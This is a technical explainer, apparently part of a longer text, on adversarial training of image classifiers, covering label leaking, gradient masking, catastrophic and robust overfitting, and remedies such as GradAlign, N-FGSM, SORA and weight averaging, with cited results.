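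If the clean score is $-0.5$ and the true label is $+1$, the network is wrong on the clean image. An attack that uses the true label changes the score to $1.5$, so the network classifies the attacked image correctly. This is label leaking as Kurakin and colleagues define it. An attack that uses the predicted label, $-1$, moves the image the other way and changes the score to $-2.5$. Replacing the true label with the predicted one removes the advantage because the attack then only reinforces the network's existing answer.

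In this example, an attack with a third of the budget would still do harm, lowering the score of an image with label $+1$ by about 0.22. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay, 2017) reports a similar pattern for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10. The network's accuracy was 92.3% on clean images, 86.0% under FGSM with a budget of 2 out of 255, and 95.2% with a budget of 16. Iterative FGSM with a budget of only 4 reduced its accuracy to 9.2%.

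They also looked for the reversal directly by comparing the gradient at each clean image with the gradient at its FGSM version, in a 20-layer network trained in the same way. The average correlation became slightly negative for budgets between about 1 and 3, which means that moving further in the original direction tended to lower the loss. They offer this only as a possible cause of label leaking, and the correlation varied widely across the 128 images they averaged.

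Their networks trained on the least-likely-class attack, so the training images included no perturbations made from the true label. Learning to recognise true-label perturbations during training therefore can't be the whole explanation. Na and colleagues argue that leaking is a natural result of one-step adversarial training, because the gradients are similar at images attacked using the true label and those attacked using the least-likely class. The effect was weaker on ImageNet, where Kurakin and colleagues' equivalent network scored 76.2% under FGSM and 76.3% on clean images.

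### Making the attack weak

A network can also score well under a one-step attack by making the attack ineffective. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, point out that one-step training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \, L\big(\theta, \; x + \delta_\theta(x, y), \; y\big)$$

where the weights $\theta$ determine both the classifier and the perturbation $\delta_\theta$. Training can lower this loss by making the network resist all small perturbations. Or it can bend the loss surface near each image until the gradient there is a poor guide to the worst perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues call the second outcome a degenerate minimum and compare it to reward hacking, in which a system satisfies its formal objective in a way its designers didn't intend. The general name for a misleading gradient is gradient masking.

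The one-step attack was weak against the ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on the least-likely-class attack, which doesn't use the true label. It produced only 7% of the loss that an iterative attack could reach, compared with 19% on an ordinary Inception v3. The adversarially trained network's loss surface was steeper than the ordinary network's, with an average gradient of 0.17 compared with 0.10, but it was steep in a direction that didn't help the attack.

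Tramèr and colleagues exposed the problem with a small change to the attack. They first moved each image by a random step of half the allowed perturbation, then computed the gradient and used the other half for the usual attack. The network's error rate rose from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps gave 58.3%, so for this network a random first step worked better than a first step along the gradient.

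The perturbations computed from the adversarially trained network were also weak. They gave Inception v4, an ordinary network, an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for perturbations from the ordinary Inception v3. Inception v4 had never trained on attacked images, so it couldn't have learned to recognise these perturbations. Its lower error rate on them is the main evidence that the adversarially trained network had done more than overfit to the attack's output.

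| | Label leaking | Gradient masking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the perturbation does | Carries information about the true label | Does little harm, because the gradient is misleading |
| Accuracy under the training attack | Can be well above clean accuracy | Usually no higher than clean accuracy |
| How to detect it | Repeat the attack with the predicted label | Start from a random step, or use another network's perturbations |

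An attack that never uses the true label can't add information about that label to the image. Masking alone therefore gives a network no obvious way to be much more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones.

Masking also requires curvature, because the one-step attack is always the strongest one available against a two-class linear model. Tramèr and colleagues' experiments on MNIST fit this. They trained several architectures with FGSM, using predicted labels to rule out leaking. The share of the achievable loss that FGSM produced fell from 17% to 0% in one convolutional network, and from 49% to 16% in a fully connected network that remained close to linear.

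Leaking and masking can occur together. In *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling*, Vivek and Babu (2020) tracked the ratio of the loss on attacked images to the loss on clean ones. During FGSM training on MNIST, the ratio rose at first, then dropped below 1 after about 2,000 training steps, so the attack was now lowering the loss. When the ratio started to fall, the network's loss on FGSM examples made with a separate, ordinary network began to rise. With a multi-step attack, the ratio levelled off and stayed high.

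Their FGSM-trained network for CIFAR-10 scored 94.04% on clean images, 98.54% under FGSM and 0.09% under seven-step PGD. On FGSM examples made with two other networks, it scored 78.70% and 86.90%. The higher score under FGSM than on clean images suggests label leaking, while the much lower scores on examples from other networks are typical of gradient masking. This pattern can appear abruptly, as in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), where accuracy under FGSM jumped just as accuracy under PGD-10 collapsed.

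Vivek and Babu treat the problem as overfitting and use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. They applied it after every non-linear layer and gradually reduced the dropout rate. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 45.66% accuracy under PGD attack, close to the 47.23% from training on PGD images, and each epoch took 187 seconds instead of 820. Accuracy on clean images was 82.01%, about 12 points lower than with plain FGSM training.

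A random first step is a less dependable remedy. When Tramèr and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with their randomised attack, it scored over 90% against that attack but 18.0% against 20-step PGD. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) still uses one-step training with a random start, perturbing a classifier's input features and recomputing the perturbation for every batch.

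### Borrowing perturbations from other networks

In ensemble adversarial training, the remedy proposed by Tramèr and colleagues, some batches use perturbations computed from the network being trained, and others use perturbations from already trained networks whose weights stay fixed. Changing the network's own weights can't weaken the perturbations from the fixed networks, so it has to learn to classify images that contain them.

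For Inception ResNet v2, a larger image network, the highest error rate under attacks transferred from networks not used in training fell from 34.5% to 27.0%. The error rate on clean images rose slightly, from 19.8% to 20.2%. The error rate under the one-step attack computed from the network itself rose from 21.4% to 26.0%, as one would expect if masking had made the earlier figure too low. The one-step attack also came closer to the strongest attack, producing 14% of the achievable loss instead of 8%.

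This protects mainly against attackers who can't see the network's weights. Iterative attacks computed from the network itself still succeeded about as often as before. The network came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition on adversarial defences, where attackers had no access to it. Most of the final entries built on it. The winner averaged 95.3% accuracy but scored as low as 11.8% against some attacks.

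Na and colleagues also found on CIFAR-10 that a lower FGSM score went with a more robust network. Adding one-step perturbations from another network to training lowered accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 16 from 95.2% to 72.9%, but raised accuracy under iterative FGSM with a budget of 4 from 9.2% to 21.1%. Using iterative perturbations from an adversarially trained network instead gave 66.7% and 33.4%.

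### Training on attacked images alone

Kurakin and colleagues kept half of each batch clean, which helps explain why their leaking network was still good at ordinary photographs. Wen, Rios and Itti (2020), in *Beneficial Perturbation Network for Defending Adversarial Examples*, include a baseline trained only on FGSM examples, with a budget of 0.3. These are its scores beside those of networks trained on clean images or on both kinds:

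| Dataset | Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Clean only | 99.01% | 18.08% |
| MNIST | Attacked only | 95.54% | 99.01% |
| MNIST | Both | 99.09% | 97.01% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Clean only | 89.17% | 11.87% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Attacked only | 65.64% | 91.49% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Both | 89.49% | 94.98% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | Clean only | 64.30% | 1.45% |
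| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | Attacked only | 18.67% | 68.52% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | Both | 66.56% | 85.75% |

Wen and colleagues attacked each network with examples computed from that same network, but they don't say how often they recomputed the training examples. The results suggest that they did so as the network's weights changed. If the examples had stayed fixed, the network would have learned a pattern based on outdated weights, and it would be unclear why it did so well against a fresh attack on its final weights.

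On TinyImageNet, the network trained only on attacked images scored 68.52% under attack, higher than the 64.30% the same architecture scored when trained and tested on clean images. That is hard to explain unless the attack used the true label and the network benefited from it. Masking could make the perturbations harmless, but it wouldn't make a heavily altered photograph easier to classify than the original.

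Clean accuracy also falls for the simpler reason that the network trains only on attacked images, which look nothing like clean ones at a budget of 0.3. Wen and colleagues note that a budget this large makes Fashion-MNIST pictures hard even for people to classify. A network trained this way still scored 18.67% on clean TinyImageNet images, where guessing would give 0.5%, so it had learned something about the photographs themselves.

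Training on both clean and attacked images restored clean accuracy on all three datasets, but the attack still raised accuracy by about 5 points on Fashion-MNIST and 19 on TinyImageNet.

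## Why does one-step adversarial training suddenly lose its robustness?

Networks trained with FGSM often become robust at first, and for many epochs they resist PGD attacks almost as well as FGSM attacks. Then, usually within a single epoch, their accuracy under PGD falls to nearly zero while their accuracy under FGSM jumps. Wong, Rice and Kolter named this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free* (2020).

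They wanted adversarial training without the cost of PGD's repeated gradient steps. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and tested it with 50-step PGD, restarted ten times from random points:

| Training attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, training stopped before the collapse | 8/255 | 71.14% | 38.86% |
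| FGSM from a random starting point | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random starting point | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random starting point | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD-7 | not stated | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Plain FGSM training left the network with no robustness. Starting each perturbation from a random point within the budget prevented this, but doubling the step size made the network lose its robustness again. The full FGSM runs took about 12 minutes each, compared with 69 minutes for the PGD-7 run.

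Clean accuracy stays high throughout catastrophic overfitting, and afterward the network still does well on FGSM images and fails only under other attacks. Networks trained on unlearnable data, by contrast, do well on perturbed images and fail on clean ones. The loss of robustness also appears on the training images, so Wong and colleagues could detect it by running five-step PGD on a single training batch.

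Pan recorded the collapse in more detail by saving the weights of an FGSM-trained network every 100 batches. PGD-10 accuracy fell from 45% to 0.5% overall, and most of that fall, from 44% to 11%, happened between two neighbouring checkpoints. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% over the same 100 batches. The cosine between the directions of the FGSM and PGD perturbations fell from 0.82 to 0.00, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. FGSM was no longer producing perturbations similar to those PGD finds, so from then on the network was in effect training on clean images.

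The cosine gives a short warning of the collapse. Measured at checkpoints every 50 batches, it declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before PGD-10 accuracy fell. A weak test can miss the collapse. Accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while the network was failing under PGD-10. Images lost their robustness in a partly predictable order, starting with those that the network had classified by the smallest margins before the collapse. This order had a correlation of 0.48 with the order in a second, separately trained network.

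### Variety and size of the perturbations

Wong and colleagues suspected that FGSM examples are too uniform. Plain FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by the full budget, so the network rarely trains on smaller changes and might resist only the largest ones. They supported this by finding that PGD perturbations against a network that had lost its robustness contained more intermediate values than those against a network that was still robust.

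Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested whether adversarial training needs intermediate perturbation values. They ran PGD-10 and then pushed each pixel's perturbation to one end of its allowed range. Training on these perturbations gave 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10. Intermediate values are therefore unnecessary, as long as the attack finds a good combination of extremes.

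They argued instead that a random start helps by making the perturbation shorter. Part of the step goes to undoing the random start, and clipping to the budget removes some of the rest. With the recommended step of 10/255, the result is about as long as an FGSM perturbation of 7/255. In runs with early stopping, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 reached 45.35% robust accuracy, about the same as the 45.60% with a random start, while plain FGSM with the full step of 8/255 reached 36.35%. A linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance, which would explain the benefit. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the method in *Make Some Noise* (2022) prevents collapse with perturbations larger than FGSM's.

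### Loss of local linearity

FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how nearly this holds with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a randomly shifted copy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\Big]$$

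Here each entry of $\eta$ is random and lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. In a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. At the same time, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% and accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM. The linearity hypothesis thus describes this network well until the collapse, but hardly at all afterwards.

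Networks also normally start with high alignment. The same network had an alignment of 0.85 with its random starting weights, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that alignment in a very wide one-layer convolutional network starts at 0.5 or higher. FGSM training therefore works at first because random networks are nearly linear within the perturbation budget, and it fails if training destroys this near-linearity.

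They saw how this happens in a one-layer network with four filters. During the collapse, one filter turned into a Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine noise. A tiny random change to the image then switched on many ReLU units, which changed the gradient. Setting this one filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They couldn't find any such filter in deep networks. Pan's results suggest that the damage there isn't confined to a few parts. Restoring the roughly one-fifth of a collapsed ResNet-18's parts that had changed most raised PGD-10 accuracy only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% for the healthy network.

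Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss that is proportional to one minus the alignment. With GradAlign, FGSM training did not collapse at budgets as large as 32/255 or in runs as long as 200 epochs. This is good evidence that collapse requires a loss of local linearity, but it doesn't explain why training destroys that linearity.

### Distorted decision boundaries

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, found that collapsed networks often resist the full FGSM step but fail partway along it. For these networks, a larger perturbation is not always a stronger attack, contrary to the usual assumption. The cubic score from the discussion of label leaking behaves the same way. For an image with a true label of $+1$ and a clean score of 0.1, a third of the step causes a mistake but the full step does not. PGD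 can find such mistakes because it takes small steps and can stop where the score is lowest.

Kim and colleagues took the images that a network classifies correctly both when clean and after the full adversarial step, and defined distortion as the fraction of them that it misclassifies at some point in between. They tracked distortion over 200 epochs of FGSM training with a random start. It appeared at epoch 22, just as PGD-7 accuracy collapsed. Around epoch 45 it disappeared and robustness returned, but after epoch 72 the distortion and the loss of robustness both came back and lasted for the rest of training.

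Distortion and PGD accuracy are linked partly by definition, because the points that count as distortion are errors that PGD can find. The measure therefore describes the failure more than it explains it. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* reports that training with a different one-step attack can collapse without this kind of boundary.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, examined the same problem across a range of step sizes and called it epsilon overfitting. They trained a network with FGSM at 8/255 until it collapsed, then varied the step size. Its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high at 6/255. When they reversed the step's direction, accuracy was high at 2/255 and low at 6/255. The loss along this line is therefore wavy, and the network resists only steps of certain sizes.

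### Triggering the collapse with added features

Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, looked for the cause in the data. They added a faint, coarse pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, with one pattern for each class:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta \, v(y)$$

Every value of $v(y)$ is $+1$ or $-1$, so $\beta$ is the strength of the pattern. Unlearnable data with one pattern per class has the same form. With a budget of 4/255 or 6/255, FGSM training doesn't collapse on ordinary CIFAR-10. On the altered images, the outcome depended on $\beta$:

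- When $\beta$ was much smaller than the budget, the network ignored the pattern and trained normally.
- When $\beta$ was much larger, the pattern was enough for robust classification, and accuracy reached 100%.
- When $\beta$ was close to the budget, training collapsed and accuracy under PGD fell to zero.

In the last case, the pattern is enough for high accuracy but not for robustness, so a robust network also has to use the photograph. Tests on images with the right pattern, no pattern and another class's pattern showed which of the two each network used. A PGD-trained network used both, as did an FGSM-trained network until it collapsed at around epoch 8. After that, the FGSM-trained network's accuracy fell on images with no pattern or the wrong one, which showed that it had come to rely on the pattern alone, as networks do under ordinary training. Its clean accuracy stayed high only because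 the "clean" images in this test contained the pattern.

They also measured the curvature of the loss. The curvature rose steeply in both kinds of adversarial training before epoch 8, then levelled off under PGD but kept climbing under FGSM, where it ended 100 times higher. Finally, they removed everything from the photographs that overlapped with the patterns. The network no longer had to combine the two to become robust, its curvature stayed low, and training did not collapse at any of the earlier settings.

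Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues infer that robustness requires the network to combine easy features with harder ones, which makes the network more non-linear. In their account, the extra curvature eventually makes FGSM ineffective. Using the harder features then no longer lowers the training loss, so the network drops them.

This is the strongest causal evidence for any of the explanations, because changing the data turned the collapse on and off. It is less certain that natural images contain features that have the same effect, though one test on unaltered classes supports the idea. Filtering fine detail out of CIFAR-10 images prevented collapse at a budget of 8/255 and raised the accuracy of FGSM training under PGD from 0.0% to 47.0%. At 16/255, accuracy was 0.0% with or without the filter.

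Adversarial training with PGD removes the effect of most noise used to make data unlearnable. Using FGSM instead to save time would probably be risky, because the noise often has about the same strength as the training budget, which is where FGSM training collapsed.

### Information in the network's own perturbation

*Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) proposes a different shortcut, called self-fitting. FGSM computes the perturbation from the network's gradient and the true label, so the network can learn to embed information in the perturbation and classify by that while ignoring the image. Self-fitting resembles label leaking, except that a previously robust network suddenly starts to rely on it.

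Teymourian and colleagues note that after a collapse, accuracy under FGSM can exceed clean accuracy. Self-fitting explains this, but the other explanations do not. Gradient masking alone would not cause it, so the perturbation must be pushing some images towards the right answer.

The network still classifies clean images well, though, so at most it uses the perturbation when there is one and the photograph when there isn't. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that after the collapse, FGSM perturbations stopped resembling the class patterns and became fine-grained noise, which they called meaningless. That noise could still carry a signal that this particular network can use, so their observation doesn't rule out self-fitting. Their filtering experiment is harder to reconcile with self-fitting. They removed fine detail from the dataset, which shouldn't stop an attack from adding its own, yet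 the network did not collapse at 8/255.

The self-fitting paper also reports the collapse in multi-step training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had already seen it in two-step PGD training, at larger perturbation budgets than with FGSM. The collapse therefore comes from a wider problem of training with an attack that is too weak for its budget, and one-step training is the most vulnerable case.

### Drift that the training loss barely registers

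Pan's explanation concerns the weights. Alongside the current weights, Pan kept an exponential moving average, which blends in a little of the new weights at each step and so smooths out recent movement. While the FGSM-trained network collapsed, the network with averaged weights kept a PGD-10 accuracy of 44% to 46%. (This required recalculating some internal statistics, without which the averaged network performs at chance.)

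Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights $\bar{w}$ to the current weights $w$:

$$w(\alpha) = \bar{w} + \alpha (w - \bar{w}), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The training loss, with the attack recomputed at every point, stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along the whole path. When the current weights were taken from after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69% to 77% along the same path. Pan concludes that the weights drift in directions where the training loss is almost flat, so training doesn't move them back.

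The path is probably less flat than the 7.5% change in loss makes it look. Pan's training used label smoothing, which assigns part of each label to the wrong classes. With the stated setting of 0.4, even a perfect network has a loss of about 1.5, while guessing gives 2.3. If the loss was measured with the same smoothed labels, a 7.5% change would be roughly a sixth of the range between those two values.

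Another difficulty is that, in Pan's own results, resetting the weights to their average doesn't stop plain FGSM training from losing its robustness. Pan attributes this to a persistent bias in the drift, which eventually shifts the average too. A persistent bias implies that something is pushing the weights in that direction.

### Which explanations compete?

Poor gradient alignment, distorted decision boundaries and epsilon overfitting are different measurements of the same change. The loss becomes nonlinear within the perturbation budget, and FGSM steps past the point where the loss is highest.

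The accounts differ on what causes the curvature. In the feature and self-fitting accounts, collapse makes it easier for the network to lower its training loss. These two differ on whether the network then relies on easy features in the data or on information in the perturbation. Both could be true of one network at different stages, if curvature first breaks the attack and the broken attack then produces perturbations that help lower the loss. In the drift account, which competes with both, collapse gives training almost no benefit.

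For plain FGSM training, the evidence favours a real gain. Accuracy under the training attack doubled in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's network, which should lower the loss considerably, and Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues could trigger a collapse by adding an easy feature. Drift is more plausible for methods with strong extra penalties, such as Pan's own. There, whether a run collapses seems to depend on chance, since even taking extra measurements, which changes the sequence of random numbers, altered which runs failed.

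### Random starts and added noise

A random start adds almost no computation, but it only raises the perturbation budget at which training fails. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest workable budget on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, and that robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) compares many fast methods under one protocol. In its released results, which Pan tabulates, training with random starts reaches 43.09% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The standard deviation between runs is 5.33 points, so the method is still unreliable at 8/255.

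The method in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) trains with FGSM, switches to PGD when it detects a collapse in robustness, and returns to FGSM once the network has recovered. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* objects that this adds computation and doesn't explain why PGD helps.

*Make Some Noise* treats noise as data augmentation. Its method, N-FGSM, adds random noise to the image, which may exceed the budget, and then takes a full FGSM step without clipping the total. It reaches 47.77% in the benchmark, almost the same as GradAlign's 47.99%, without GradAlign's roughly threefold slowdown. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) suggests why the two methods perform similarly. It simplifies GradAlign step by step until only noise on the image remains, and finds that the noise works by making the network more locally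 linear.

### Changing the shape or length of the step

FGSM moves every pixel value by the full budget, even where the gradient is close to zero and its sign means little. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, blame collapse on the combination of this rule with gradients concentrated in a few pixels. They measure concentration by

$$\text{PR}_1 = \left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2$$

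where $g$ is the gradient with respect to the image. If all 3,072 entries have the same size, the value is 3,072. If ten equal entries make up the whole gradient, it is 10. The value drops sharply when a network collapses.

Their attack replaces the L-infinity norm with an $L^p$ norm, which gives the perturbation

$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(g) \left(\frac{|g|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

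With infinite $p$ the attack is FGSM, and with $p = 2$ each pixel moves in proportion to its gradient. No fixed value of $p$ worked well everywhere. Training on CIFAR-10 collapsed when $p$ was 32 or more, while values of 2 or 4 gave weak robustness. Mehouachi and Jabari therefore choose $p$ separately for each image and lower it when the gradient is concentrated.

The method takes 1.02 times as long as FGSM training. On ImageNet with a budget of 6/255, it reached 19.79% accuracy under PGD, compared with 17.12% for N-FGSM and 0.08% for plain FGSM. At 2/255 it had no advantage over plain FGSM. Lowering $p$ also shortens the perturbation. At $p = 32$, the longest possible perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image is about 78% as long as FGSM's, so some of the benefit may come from the shorter step, which helps regardless of concentration. The method's best CIFAR-10 result under AutoAttack, 49.62%, uses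 a noisy start and an additional consistency term, although the paper presents the method as noiseless.

SORA adjusts the length of the step. Let $g$ be the gradient used for the attack and $g'$ the gradient at the attacked image. Training already computes nearly everything needed for $g'$ when it updates the weights. The step size for the next batch is

$$\alpha^* = \min\left(\alpha_{\max}, \; \frac{\alpha_0}{1 - v}\right), \qquad v \approx \frac{\text{sign}(g) \cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

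where $v$ is a running average and $\alpha_0$ is a constant. If the loss is linear, $g'$ equals $g$, $v$ is 1 and the step is as long as allowed. As the loss bends, $v$ falls and the step shrinks. The method then draws the step for each pixel value at random between zero and $\alpha^*$.

The cosine between $g$ and $g'$ also gives early warning of the loss of robustness. In one FGSM run, it began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

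On CIFAR-10, SORA chose the maximum step almost all the time, so adjusting the step hardly mattered. The adjustment made a large difference on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, where SORA reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack and N-FGSM reached 1.90%. The main comparisons used published settings for the older methods. Teymourian and colleagues also searched for better settings, but found none that worked on PathMNIST without a significant loss elsewhere. They stress the value of varied perturbations, but in their own tests the adjustment mattered much more. Removing it lowered accuracy under PGD-10 on PathMNIST from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random variation between pixels lowered it only to 45.35%.

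### Resetting to averaged weights

Pan's remedy changes the network's weights rather than the attack. After each epoch, it measures PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 validation images. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its previous best, it replaces the current weights with the averaged ones. The reset adds no computation, since the benchmark's protocol already requires the average and the validation test. However, the underlying training method is slower than most fast methods because it penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images.

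Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets. With resets enabled, none of the four runs collapsed, and their average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%, but only one of them triggered a reset. The clearest evidence comes from that run, which finished at 50.61% with a threshold of 8 points. When the threshold was 10, the reset came one epoch later and the run finished at 7.94%. Pan acknowledges that four runs without a collapse are statistically consistent with a true failure rate as high as 53%.

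The trigger can also miss a failure. One run kept a validation accuracy of 59.2% under PGD-10 while its test accuracy under PGD-50 fell to 25.6%. With plain FGSM training, resets gave only 38.34% accuracy, no better than using the averaged weights at the end of training.

| Remedy | What it changes | Cost | Accuracy under AutoAttack, budget 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random start | Where the attack begins | About the same as FGSM | CIFAR-10: 43.09% |
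| N-FGSM | Adds noise to the image before the attack | About the same as FGSM | CIFAR-10: 47.77%; PathMNIST: 1.90%; ImageNet-100: 15.52% |
| GradAlign | Penalises changes in gradient direction | About 3 times FGSM | CIFAR-10: 47.99% |
| Adaptive $L^p$ norm | Moves pixels with small gradients less | 1.02 times FGSM | CIFAR-10: 49.62%, with noise and a consistency term |
| SORA | Shortens the step when the loss bends | Close to FGSM | PathMNIST: 35.54%; ImageNet-100: 18.56% |
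| Reset to averaged weights | Undoes recent weight changes | 1.05 hours, against 0.7 to 0.8 for the strongest fast methods with two forward passes | CIFAR-10: 50.45% |
| PGD with averaged weights | Uses a multi-step attack | About 2 hours | CIFAR-10: 50.49% |

On CIFAR-10 at this budget, the best fast methods now match multi-step training. They are much less reliable elsewhere, and results from different groups can conflict. On ImageNet with a budget of 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that training with a random start collapsed after three epochs, while plain FGSM did not. In Mehouachi and Jabari's comparison, which fine-tunes pre-trained networks at the same budget, plain FGSM collapsed and the random start reached 16.49%. None of the explanations predicts which of the two will fail in a given setting.

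## How does this differ from ordinary overfitting to the training set?

In most of the failures described so far, the networks do well on new images as long as the perturbations come from the training attack, so these failures are not overfitting in the textbook sense. But multi-step adversarial training can lead to textbook overfitting, where a network resists PGD much better on its training images than on new ones.

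The robust generalisation gap is the difference between a network's accuracy on attacked training images and its accuracy on attacked test images (*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, 2026). In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with PGD. The network fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly, a gap of about 50 points. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%, so the overfitting mainly affected its robustness. On MNIST, the gap was small.

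### Robustness that peaks and then declines

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that robustness on new images can also decline as training continues, which they called robust overfitting. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, using PGD-10 with a budget of 8/255, and divided the learning rate by ten after epochs 100 and 150. The error rate on attacked test images fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, while the error on attacked training images kept falling.

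Clean test error improved slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so monitoring it would not have revealed the overfitting. In ordinary training, deep networks can usually fit their training set completely without losing test accuracy, so practitioners often train for as long as they can. In adversarial training, doing this makes the network less robust to attacks on test data.

Rice and colleagues saw the same decline in robustness on other datasets. Robust test error rose from 39.0% at its best to 45.6% at the end of training on SVHN, and from 71.9% to 78.6% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%, and clean error rose too. Lowering the learning rate more smoothly did not prevent the decline, and the best robust error was worse. Larger networks were more robust overall but still lost robustness late in training.

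The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the epoch with the best robust accuracy. It also changes how researchers should interpret earlier results. TRADES, which penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images, had a reported robust error of 43.4%, which appeared to be a large improvement on PGD training. When Rice and colleagues trained a network with TRADES to the end, its robust error was 50.6%. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 42.3%, using the same architecture and test attack as the original TRADES result.

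That comparison used the test set to choose the best epoch, which is slightly unfair. But choosing it with 1,000 held-out images worked almost as well, as the first row below shows. These are robust test errors for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Remedy | Best epoch | End of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early stopping with held-out images | 46.7% | 46.9% (epoch chosen by the held-out images) |
| L1 penalty on the weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
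| L2 penalty on the weights | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout, which masks part of each image | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| 500,000 extra images labelled by a classifier | 40.2% | 47.1% |

Only the extra images did much better than early stopping, and only at the best epoch. Their final average error was worse because the error swung widely between epochs, though robustness did not decline steadily as it did elsewhere. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes early stopping and weight averaging as partial remedies.

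### New images under the training attack

One test separates robust overfitting from the two other failures: does the learned rule hold for new images under the training attack?

| Failure | Does the rule hold? | What exposes the failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortcut learning on unlearnable data | Yes. Liu and colleagues' network did almost as well on test images as on training images in the shuffled test | Clean images |
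| Catastrophic overfitting | Yes. Pan's network still resisted FGSM after the collapse | A stronger attack, even on training images |
| Robust overfitting | Less and less. Robust test error rose from 43.2% to 51.4% | New images under the same attack |

Rice and colleagues also showed that robust overfitting can happen without catastrophic overfitting. They trained with FGSM from a random start, using a step size of 7/255 to avoid a collapse in robustness. The network stayed fairly robust, but its robust test error rose from 53.7% to 59.8%. A stronger training attack therefore prevents catastrophic overfitting but not robust overfitting.

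Similarly, adversarial training counteracts many of the shortcuts in unlearnable data, but a network trained this way can still overfit robustly.

### How many images does robustness need?

Schmidt and colleagues argued that a dataset can be large enough for clean accuracy and far too small for robustness. Their main model resembles the earlier worked example. Each input is

$$x = y\theta + \text{noise}$$

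where $\theta$ has $d$ entries of typical size 1. The noise in each entry has standard deviation $\sigma = c\,d^{1/4}$, where $c$ is a small constant. The learner averages $y_i x_i$ over $n$ training examples and uses the result, $w$, as the weights of a linear classifier. A rough calculation shows why the two requirements differ:

1. The weights equal $\theta$ plus leftover noise of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ per entry.
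2. For a clean input with label $+1$, the score $w \cdot x$ averages about $d$.
3. With a single training example, the score's standard deviation is about $\sigma^2\sqrt{d}$, or $c^2 d$. Signal and noise grow at the same rate, so one example is enough for 99% clean accuracy in any dimension, if $c$ is small enough.
4. An attack with an L-infinity budget of $\varepsilon$ lowers the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. While leftover noise dominates the weights, this is about $\varepsilon d\sigma/\sqrt{n}$.
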